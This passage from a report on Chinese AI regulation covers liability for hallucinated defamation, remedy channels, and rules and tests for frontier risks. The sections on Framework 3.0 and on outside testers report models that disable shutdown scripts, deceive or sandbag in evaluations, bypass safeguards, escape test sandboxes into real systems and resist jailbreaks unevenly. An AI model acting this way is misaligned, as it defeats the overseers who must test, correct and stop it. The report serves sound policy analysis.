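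The judgments are consistent with this approach. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the appeal court compared the platform with an ordinary provider in the same industry and asked whether it had taken the measures that current technology allowed. The SPC Opinions list a company's precautions as one of several factors, and none of their articles makes a filing number a defence.

### Whether a breach proves fault

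If a company had no working complaint channel, Cheng would treat the breach itself as negligence, provided that the rule requiring the channel is meant to prevent false or harmful output. Xu also finds that providers' fault usually consists of breaking protective rules, such as those on lawful training data and clear labelling instructions. The Guangzhou court reasoned similarly when it derived the website operator's duty of care from the Interim Measures.

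Xiong objects to this use of the Interim Measures, arguing that rules implementing public-law statutes on cybersecurity and data should not directly decide private copyright disputes. He also finds the Measures inconsistent, because one article defines the company as a service provider and another gives it the responsibilities of a content producer. A regulator may have good reasons to blur the two roles, but in a copyright case, whether the company is directly liable can depend on which role it has.

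His objection is strongest when the breach has little to do with the harm. A missing "AI-generated" label did not cause a website to copy Ultraman, and an audio label in the wrong format would not have caused the accusation against Gao. A missing complaint channel, by contrast, would have kept her from stopping the accusation. The more defensible position is therefore that a breach supports a finding of fault when the rule guards against the kind of harm that occurred and the breach contributed to it. Courts have not yet stated this as a general rule.

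In his journal article of March 2026, Cheng says that the statutory duties require proper precautions, and that a provider that has taken them is not in breach merely because its model gives a false answer. This is a milder view of the duties than he took two months earlier in his comment on the Hangzhou judgment for Song and Wu.

Gao might avoid some of this argument by suing over incorrect personal information. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, proposes that courts presume fault when the defendant is a personal information processor and apply the ordinary fault rule to everyone else. If a court agreed, the company would need its test results and complaint records to prove it had been careful.

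### What the regulator and the court can order

The CAC need not wait for Gao's lawsuit before suspending the service or ordering the company to correct the model. A correction order could also protect other people the model falsely accuses. But the CAC cannot award Gao compensation, and its published campaigns give her little assurance that it would treat one person's complaint as urgent.

A court can focus on Gao's own case. Cheng points out that under Article 995 of the Civil Code, a claim to stop an infringement of reputation requires neither fault nor proof of damage. Gao could therefore win an order even against a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. She could also apply for an injunction before judgment if she faced serious and irreversible harm, the condition reported in CADE Project's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. She might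 meet that condition if she were about to lose her job over an invented conviction.

Damages are harder to obtain, and Xu expects them to be low because each answer usually reaches one user at a time and the loss is difficult to calculate. He proposes a fixed statutory range so that victims who cannot prove an exact loss still receive something. He also proposes that the company send a correction to everyone who received the false answer, using stored chat records if privacy rules allow, or otherwise publish corrections on a dedicated page. Direct corrections would help Gao more than the apology ordered in Nanjing, because they would reach the people who had read the accusation.

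The channels differ mainly in who can use them and how early they work:

| Channel | Who can start it | When it acts | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the provider | A user or affected person | After a false answer | Correction or blocking |
| Model filing | The provider, which must apply | Before public launch | Changes to the model or documents |
| CAC supervision | The CAC, including after a tip-off | After launch | Records, correction, suspension |
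| Claim to stop, or injunction | A person whose rights are infringed or threatened | Once there is an identifiable threat | An end to the output and measures to prevent more |
| Damages claim | A person who has suffered harm | After the harm | Compensation |
| Judicial recommendation | A court | Usually after a case reveals a wider problem | Nothing binding |

Gao can use several of these channels at once. She cannot reopen the filing, although it is the only channel in the table through which the state examines a model before the public can use it.

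### How far judgments influence rules

Rules have a well-documented influence on judgments, since the Hangzhou and Guangzhou courts both relied on the Interim Measures. Judgments have also influenced court policy, as the two hallucination cases informed the SPC Opinions.

There is much less evidence that judgments have changed the CAC's rules or TC260's standards. The security standard was final in April 2025, eight months before the Hangzhou court announced its ruling on hallucinations, so the ruling cannot have shaped it. In China Daily's *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion*, a judge says the Beijing voice ruling set boundaries for AI and helped regulate the technology. The ruling may well have made companies more careful about consent, but the judge doesn't cite any rule or standard that changed because of it. Xiao Wan, the Hangzhou judge, hopes decisions on fault will gradually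 produce new standards.

Later rules sometimes cover the same ground as earlier cases, but this doesn't prove a connection. The 2026 measures on AI companions came after the Beijing judgment about a celebrity's unauthorised digital double, but the judgment concerned the celebrity's name and image, while the measures deal mostly with users' dependence, crises and the protection of children. Regulators could have written the measures in response to AI companion products rather than the judgment.

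A court can formally pass on what it learns from a case through a judicial recommendation (*sifa jianyi*), a letter that describes a problem and proposes a remedy to a company or public body. After Gao's case, a court could advise the company to improve its complaint channel, or suggest that the CAC require more test questions about invented criminal records. The recipient would not have to agree. Published accounts of the leading generative AI cases do not mention such a letter to a developer or the CAC, so its influence in this field remains a possibility.

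According to Zhao, the SPC asks courts in its Opinions to coordinate with cyberspace regulators, police, prosecutors and market regulators, and to combine industry self-regulation, administrative supervision and judicial protection. China Daily's *AI related court cases surge in Beijing* had reported a similar call for cooperation in September 2025. Neither account describes a procedure requiring courts to send their findings to the CAC, or requiring the CAC to give courts its filing records.

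Courts and regulators do have some contact. Officials from the national and Beijing intellectual property offices attended the hearing on the speech recordings, as did representatives of more than ten internet companies. The Beijing case collection also combines material from courts, prosecutors and the market regulator. Regulators can thus learn from judgments without a formal recommendation, but their attendance at a hearing is not evidence that they later changed a rule.

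### Why damages claims cannot control a future risk

Gao can sue because the model has already generated an accusation against her. If a developer released a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, nobody could claim damages before it was used that way, however careless the developer had been, because there would be no loss to compensate.

Under Chinese law, a person can ask a court to remove a danger to their personality rights before harm occurs, but they must be able to identify a threat to their own rights. Gao can show that the chatbot is likely to accuse her again, whereas the future victims of a cyberattack usually don't know they will be victims. Similarly, Xu would compensate for output that has not yet recurred only if it is likely to recur and the provider cannot readily reduce that likelihood. A small chance of a disaster would not meet that test, even if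 the expected harm were enormous.

The threat of a later lawsuit can still encourage precautions, but only if the developer expects victims to sue, prove their case and recover enough to matter. Awards so far give a large company little reason to worry. In the voice case, for example, the two companies held liable for damages had to pay only 250,000 yuan between them. After a catastrophe, by contrast, the losses could exceed everything the developer owned.

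Article 1175 of the Civil Code makes third parties liable for harm they cause, and Xu applies it to people who use a model's output to injure others. On this reading, the attacker would be liable for a cyberattack and the developer often would not be. Cheng would hold a provider jointly liable if it knew, or should have known, that a user was generating defamatory material and failed to intervene. A similar rule might cover a developer that ignored clear signs of an attack, but it would be much harder to apply to one that had never tested for the danger.

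Damages can fail to control even ordinary harms when those harms are numerous and small. According to Xu, generative AI causes infringements on a large scale but does little harm to each victim, so few people sue and the total award stays far below the total harm. He concludes that administrative penalties need to supplement private claims. Prosecutors and certain organisations can sue on behalf of many people over unlawful handling of personal information, which reduces the problem of small claims, but they too can sue only if there is an infringement.

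Even if no one has been harmed, a regulator can require tests before release, refuse to accept a filing or suspend a service because the danger is too great. Whether it does so for the most serious risks depends on what its rules and tests cover.

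## Whether any requirement covers severe risks from frontier models

No published Chinese rule specifically requires a developer to test a frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its time) for severe risks before release. Severe risks are large-scale harms, such as a biological or cyber attack carried out with a model's help, or a system escaping human control. Chinese officials have written about these risks in growing detail since 2024, mostly in TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. One set of binding rules, on ethics review, could cover some of these risks indirectly.

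### How the framework's warnings have changed

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The introduction presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023. According to Geopolitechs' summary, the framework listed access to knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons among the dangers of using AI, and an AI beyond human control among the indirect effects on society. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that TC260 could not rule out this last scenario, in which a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

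Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. In its scenario, AI could first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained as protection against dangers to human survival. The new version also gave more practical advice. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, such as a way to restore an earlier version of a model during development, and notes that TC260 now suggested kill switches.

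TC260 drafted version 3.0 with research bodies and companies under the CAC's guidance, and published it on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua, the participants included the CAC's data and technology support centre.

The largest change is that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists some warning signs of loss of control among the present flaws of models, whereas the 2024 text described loss of control as a future possibility. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites reported cases in which models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script and carried on working. Other models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In another case, a model trying to raise its test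 score broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems.

TC260 does not name the companies involved, but the last case closely resembles an incident that Zheng describes in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026). During an internal OpenAI security test, agents escaped their test environment, entered the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face and read some private data. Zheng warns against concluding from such cases that AI is already out of control. They show that models can break out under certain test conditions, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use or how much damage it would do.

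TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. In China's own filing system, officials who question a model through a test account would learn little about its worst behaviour if the model could detect the test.

The preface to version 3.0 adds a concern about AI that improves itself. TC260 sees signs that models are already learning and optimising on their own in a self-accelerating process, and calls for vigilance over whether humans will lose control of the speed and direction of progress. It proposes research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, but in the same passage calls promoting AI innovation the "first" task.

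### Misuse, agents and open weights

In Version 3.0's section on how AI affects cybersecurity, TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known attack samples may fail against them. It also says that an agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, might decide by itself to attack another system while pursuing a legitimate goal, and cause a large incident without warning.

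Agents have their own section and an appendix on managing their risks. The section covers ordinary security failures, such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says agents are getting new emphasis because models have moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so mistakes made online can have physical consequences.

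TC260 warns that users can remove or bypass the safeguards on open-weight models, and that developers cannot repair every copy once people have downloaded the models. It doesn't treat closed release as the safe choice either, because developers of closed models set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit the models.

This fits with how Beijing has behaved. Webster concludes that officials did not regard the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, three leading Chinese models, as an unacceptable risk. Officials could view stronger models differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce "tiered governance", although no such rule exists yet.

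Official attention to biological and chemical misuse is more scattered. Geopolitechs notes that version 2.0 repeated the warning about weapons knowledge in more detail. In November 2025, a government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the white paper was apparently the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger, but its sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention AI. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, a Concordia AI headline reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and risks involving AI and biology.

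None of this has reached the tests for model filing, which have no category for help with weapons.

### How far the framework binds

Wen told CCTV News that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can measure companies against it. Companies that follow it may also gain customers' trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, had described version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations.

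If the framework became binding, it would change the rules in two important ways. First, TC260 recommends grading risks by the setting in which a system works, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, whereas the Interim Measures contain no capability threshold. Because the grade depends partly on scale, however, a powerful model that is used only by its developer could receive a low one. Second, the framework includes safety guidelines for research and development, a stage that most of the Interim Measures do not cover.

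Officials accept that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Model filing already includes self-assessment and official review. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments, which leaves the choice to the company.

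### The paragraph that TC260 dropped

TC260-003 had a paragraph on long-term risks that asked providers to watch for such dangers, but TC260 left it out of GB/T 45654-2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* observed that the first national AI security standards, like the previous year's drafts, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. TC260 had therefore probably settled on the narrower scope earlier, rather than making a late cut. Leaving the paragraph out made little practical difference, because asking providers to watch for a danger is much weaker than requiring them to pass a test. The omission matters more as a sign of TC260's priorities, because it came just as TC260 was turning the document into a national standard.

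### Ethics review before a project begins

The ethics review measures apply before a project goes ahead, whether or not the developer plans a public service. MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final version, which AI Safety in China dates to 2 April 2026 rather than March. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review their projects, whereas the draft required a committee only "where conditions permit".

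An institution can pay a third-party service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. A service centre may also carry out this review, but not for a project it has already reviewed. This prevents a centre from checking its own work, though a company's committee still reviews projects the company wants to pursue.

How relevant this is to severe risks depends on which projects count as high-risk. China's general rules on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, give some indication. Their list for expert review includes algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. An agent that controls industrial machinery would probably belong on such a list. A large public chatbot might too, given how broadly the CAC reads similar words about public opinion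 in the Interim Measures. But the experts would be reviewing the chatbot for its influence on society, and nothing in those categories requires them to check whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

Supporting standards may determine what reviewers look for. Two state-affiliated institutes plan to write these standards, on subjects including risk assessment and the skills reviewers need. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, is also considering setting up its own review centre.

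CAICT's published views suggest that loss of control won't be its top priority. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to Concordia AI, CAICT judged loss of control to be very severe but unlikely in the near term, so it gave the risk "medium-low" priority while calling for long-term monitoring. The 2026 escapes from test environments have since made the low estimate of likelihood harder to defend. CAICT also observed that Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks.

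### The planned benchmark and the agent standards

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is led by MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a common testing platform to help companies comply. The benchmark is to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

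The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. These numbers match those in the security standard GB/T 45654-2025, so the centre very likely reused that list, which does not include bioweapons or escape from human control. The centre also plans stress tests and fuzzing (bombarding a system with large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks), and it wants to curb jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The standard does not require a separate test of this kind. A model that resists jailbreaks better would also be harder to misuse for an attack, even if no benchmark question concerned attacks.

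CAICT has run tests much closer to a severe risk. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI on measures including whether they would write malicious software, and published the full results in November 2025. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. CAICT rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Concordia AI's account mentions no regulatory consequence for the high-risk models. State-affiliated testers can therefore measure this danger, but regulators do not require a good result before release.

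Work on agents has gone further. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 security threats across perception, planning, memory and action. The report proposed eight standards, six of which it prioritized for the next one to two years. A general security framework comes first. Other planned subjects include testing, connections between agents, groups of agents working together, and the classification of applications by security level. On 12 and 13 May, TC260's new AI safety working group met in Shanghai with more than 350 representatives. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

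The report is mostly about immediate problems, such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. AI Safety in China found some concern about human control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene. The CAC and other agencies also addressed human control in joint guidelines issued in May. As The Straits Times describes them, developers are to become better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

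This phrase probably covers failures more ordinary than the scenario in the 2024 framework. An agent that deletes a company's files and ignores a command to stop is out of control in practice, even if it has no plan to seek power. But some precautions help in both situations, including narrow permissions, activity logs and a stop function the agent cannot disable.

### What each instrument requires

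| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who it covers | Before release | Who checks | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Developers, service providers and users | Suggested precautions, matched to the level of risk | No required check, though regulators may use it as a yardstick | No penalty of its own |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In practice, through model filing | Providers of public generative AI services | Tests for 31 risks, mostly about content | The company, then the provincial office and the CAC | No filing number |
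| Ethics review measures | Yes | Universities, research institutes and companies | Committee review, plus expert review of high-risk projects | The institution's committee or a service centre | The project should not go ahead |
| MIIT-backed benchmark | No | Generative AI models | Nothing so far | The research centre and its partners | None announced |
| CAC guidelines on agents | As policy guidance | Developers of agents | Ways to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour | Regulators, under their existing powers | Penalties only if the company also breaks another rule |
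| Planned agent standards | Not yet | Developers of agents | Probably security tests | Undecided | Undecided |

A developer that offers a chatbot to the public must pass an official test, but the test mainly covers content. A developer that uses its model only internally avoids that test and answers only to an ethics committee, which may be its own. Developers that only publish model weights may be in a similar position.

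TC260's September 2025 guidelines on emergency response classify and grade AI security incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### What leaders say about loss of control

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies the speech as his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January he had raised the problem for future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body. The change is significant because a speech by Xi can redirect ministries more effectively than a technical committee can.

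Xi's meaning is less clear. DigiChina's commentary finds no firm evidence that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match its developer's intentions. But it points to Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as a possible hint, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

Other statements present the danger as mainly foreign. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That concern could lead China to strengthen its network defences without imposing any new duty on Chinese developers. Chinese models also pose a danger. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August.

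The government has shown little interest in slowing development. When several heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month, Xi repeated his statement about human control in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The ministry's remark doesn't rule out required safety tests, but it does suggest that any test likely to cause long delays would meet resistance.

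Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the Shanghai conference, finds that Chinese authorities are focused on information security and politically sensitive content, and predicts that proposals about loss of control will gain little support. The published rules and penalties back up this account. However, the CAC's September warning and version 3.0 came later, and they suggest that it no longer describes what regulators discuss.

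### Whether the framework will lead to binding rules

Chinese AI rules have often begun as non-binding documents. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling AI content in August 2023, and two years later companies had to comply with a mandatory standard on the same subject. TC260-003 likewise became the basis for the assessments in model filing. According to Geopolitechs, the framework's first version was valuable mainly because it laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. TC260 writes both the framework and the standards under the CAC's guidance, so it could turn a warning in the framework into a test in a standard without first persuading another ministry.

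The record since September 2024 gives reasons for doubt, because TC260 has missed two good opportunities to put its warnings into practice. When it completed GB/T 45654-2025 seven months later, it left out weapons knowledge and loss of control, although it had already warned of both. The emergency response guidelines, which it published one week after version 2.0, did not explicitly address frontier risks either. The warnings have become longer and more specific in two years, but no developer has had to pass a test because of them.

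One explanation is that severe risks are harder to turn into a standard. A reviewer can judge whether an answer insults an ethnic group, but needs specialist knowledge to judge whether laboratory instructions would work. Publishing the test questions could also help an attacker. These difficulties explain a delay in setting pass marks better than they explain why the emergency guidelines omit severe risks, since the guidelines could have named them without describing how to test for them.

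The prospects also differ by risk. Binding standards for agents seem fairly likely, because businesses already suffer from leaks and unauthorised actions and want dependable products. Those standards would probably provide some protection against loss of control. Tests for cyber misuse are also plausible, since CAICT has a method for them and the security ministry has reason to want them. For biological misuse and self-improving AI, the public record contains warnings but no planned standard devoted to either, so the view that these documents express concern without creating obligations is more convincing for those risks.

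TC260-003 quickly gained practical force because the Interim Measures already required a security assessment but did not specify how to conduct it. The CAC could add severe risks to that assessment for services offered to the public, but it would need a different legal basis to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of one of the model AI laws, wants a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers do not yet agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

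A third group of scholars, at Nanjing University, proposed a shorter "basic law" in April 2026. It would ban uses that harm national security or support terrorism, and treat some systems as high-risk because of capabilities such as large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making and social mobilisation. These capabilities are much closer to the CAC's traditional concerns than to the risk that a model could help design a weapon.

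## Judging the state's capacity and willingness from what developers do

A binding rule on severe risks would achieve little unless the state could enforce it and wanted to. The state would need the legal power to stop a release and enough technical ability to tell which models are dangerous. It would also have to be willing to accept the economic cost when a profitable model comes out late or in a weaker form. Developers' behavior is another test of the state's capacity and willingness, since developers probably know better than outsiders which requirements officials take seriously.

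### Political content, where the requirements are firm

The CAC can delay the filing of a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers, and its officials can recognise such answers without laboratory tests. Developers therefore have good reason to comply, and two academic studies suggest they do.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the exercise 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors, with one describing Liu Xiaobo, the jailed Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

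Some of this gap could come from missing training data. Censors have been deleting material from the Chinese internet for decades, so the Chinese text used to train a model may include nothing about some events. But Pan and Xu also asked their questions in English, where the models would have learned from a wider range of sources, and the Chinese models were still more restrictive than the American ones. This suggests that developers' deliberate adjustments matter more than missing data.

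Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Information suppression in large language models*. They compared DeepSeek's answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts with the reasoning it wrote before each answer. DeepSeek often included sensitive material in its reasoning but omitted or reworded it in the answer.

Neither study isolates the effect of regulation. Even without the filing tests, a Chinese developer might censor its model out of commercial caution or because it expects trouble from the authorities. A better design would compare the same model before and after filing, or one company's domestic and overseas versions. The refusal rates also don't measure compliance, because the security standard penalises a model that refuses too many ordinary questions about China's history and political system. The models in Pan and Xu's study are now several generations old.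 Still, a gap of about 30 percentage points is hard to explain without political control of some kind.

Even on politics, officials have limited the burden they place on companies. Early Chinese chatbots were often built on open models such as Llama, which had learned from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, officials drafted a rule that all training data must comply with the state's information controls, but did not put it into effect. The rule would have set companies back by months. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that regulation probably slows Chinese developers, but only those aiming for public products, so it was unlikely to hold back frontier work.

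### What developers publish about severe risks

Safety testing is much harder to see. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, looked for safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases (3.6 percent) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and 9 (1.1 percent) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

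The count covers only published safety evaluations, and companies may have run tests that they kept private. For example, any company that filed a model had to complete a security assessment, which the CAC does not publish. The count also includes a period before ChatGPT, when few companies anywhere published such results. No Chinese rule requires developers to publish a safety evaluation, so the count shows what they did voluntarily and is not evidence that they broke the rules.

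The timing is more worrying than the total. For 22 of the 31 releases, the results came out after launch. If the developer had also published the weights by then, a bad result came too late to stop people from downloading them.

Some large developers have become more open since the count ended. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for its Hy4 model. It was the first system card from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. These are only a few releases over a few months, but others are likely to notice what these companies do.

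### What outside testers have found

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors severe risks from leading models. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, it reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

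Changes in the tests may explain part of the August rise, since Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July. A risk index can also rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no weaker. The platform covers American models as well as Chinese ones, so its overall trends do not reflect Chinese developers alone.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 appeared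 to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

A joint US–UK evaluation of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model from July, reached a similar conclusion about cyber misuse. Webster quotes the evaluation as finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". The evaluators rated its offensive cyber abilities well below those of the best American models.

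American officials have a competitive interest in finding fault with Chinese models, but Chinese testers have found problems too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. During long tasks, however, the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. This may be the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned. Thorbecke also describes how a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of loss of control were already present.

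Nobody has asked the same Chinese models political and biological questions under the same conditions, so the refusal rates are not directly comparable. But the pattern is what one would expect from the filing tests. Developers have trained their models to avoid answers that would fail the tests and have been less consistent about dangers the tests leave out.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two developers have nevertheless limited their own releases because of cyber risk. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is known for its hacking ability, on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The model found vulnerabilities in software including the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache products.

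Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of this risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Thorbecke adds that the company carried out security reviews and then released the weights in stages. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software but does not make the model less capable. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once its weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

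Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The weights became public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

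For an open-weight model, removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. A user who downloads the weights can strip out the refusals fairly easily, but has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. The score of 81 percent shows this method's limits. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably ordinary skill with code, which no developer wants to remove.

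#### Whether the state prompted the restraint

No public order required either decision, but there are some signs of official interest. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and the following month Z.ai delayed releasing its model weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* suggests that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a model with alarming abilities.

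Other evidence suggests that the companies acted on their own. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told an Asia Society contributor in July that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. Chinese developers could also follow the example of Anthropic, which had already restricted access to Mythos. A company can still sell online access to a model if it withholds the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the October export-control proposal, but Moonshot must have chosen the training data before then, so the published proposal cannot explain that choice.

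The most likely explanation is a mix of commercial caution and a wish to stay ahead of regulators. The officials' aims are also unclear. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the discussion of export controls came from concern about AI going wrong or fear that Chinese technology would leak abroad. A ministry that mainly wants to stop leaks could approve a dangerous model for domestic use.

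### The argument that the release gate already exists

Hogue-Spears (2026) argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add very little to control a highly capable model. Companies already submit evidence before launch, so officials could start testing for dangerous capabilities by writing new standards, without a new legal theory.

Hogue-Spears proposes three additions. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, and would face stricter checks after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools. Regulators could also set conditions in a filing on who may use the model. He expects a very capable model to go first to government agencies and trusted institutions, then to customers through a monitored API, and later to consumers in a reduced version.

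He contrasts this with the United States, which put its controls together within a month. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary testing scheme. Later that month the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company suspended both worldwide because it could not verify users' nationality. In China, companies already know the procedure and have staff who prepare filings, so the state would not have to improvise.

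The argument is convincing about the state's legal power over public chatbots, since the CAC could add new tests to the assessment it already requires. But the CAC would still need people who could run those tests.

### Missing expertise

China has people who can test for severe risks. The think tank CAICT expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. But CAICT has not covered severe risks consistently. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the original benchmark of April 2024 included power-seeking by models, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination.

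CAICT also relies on companies to volunteer their models, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to register models for its 2026 assessments and planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

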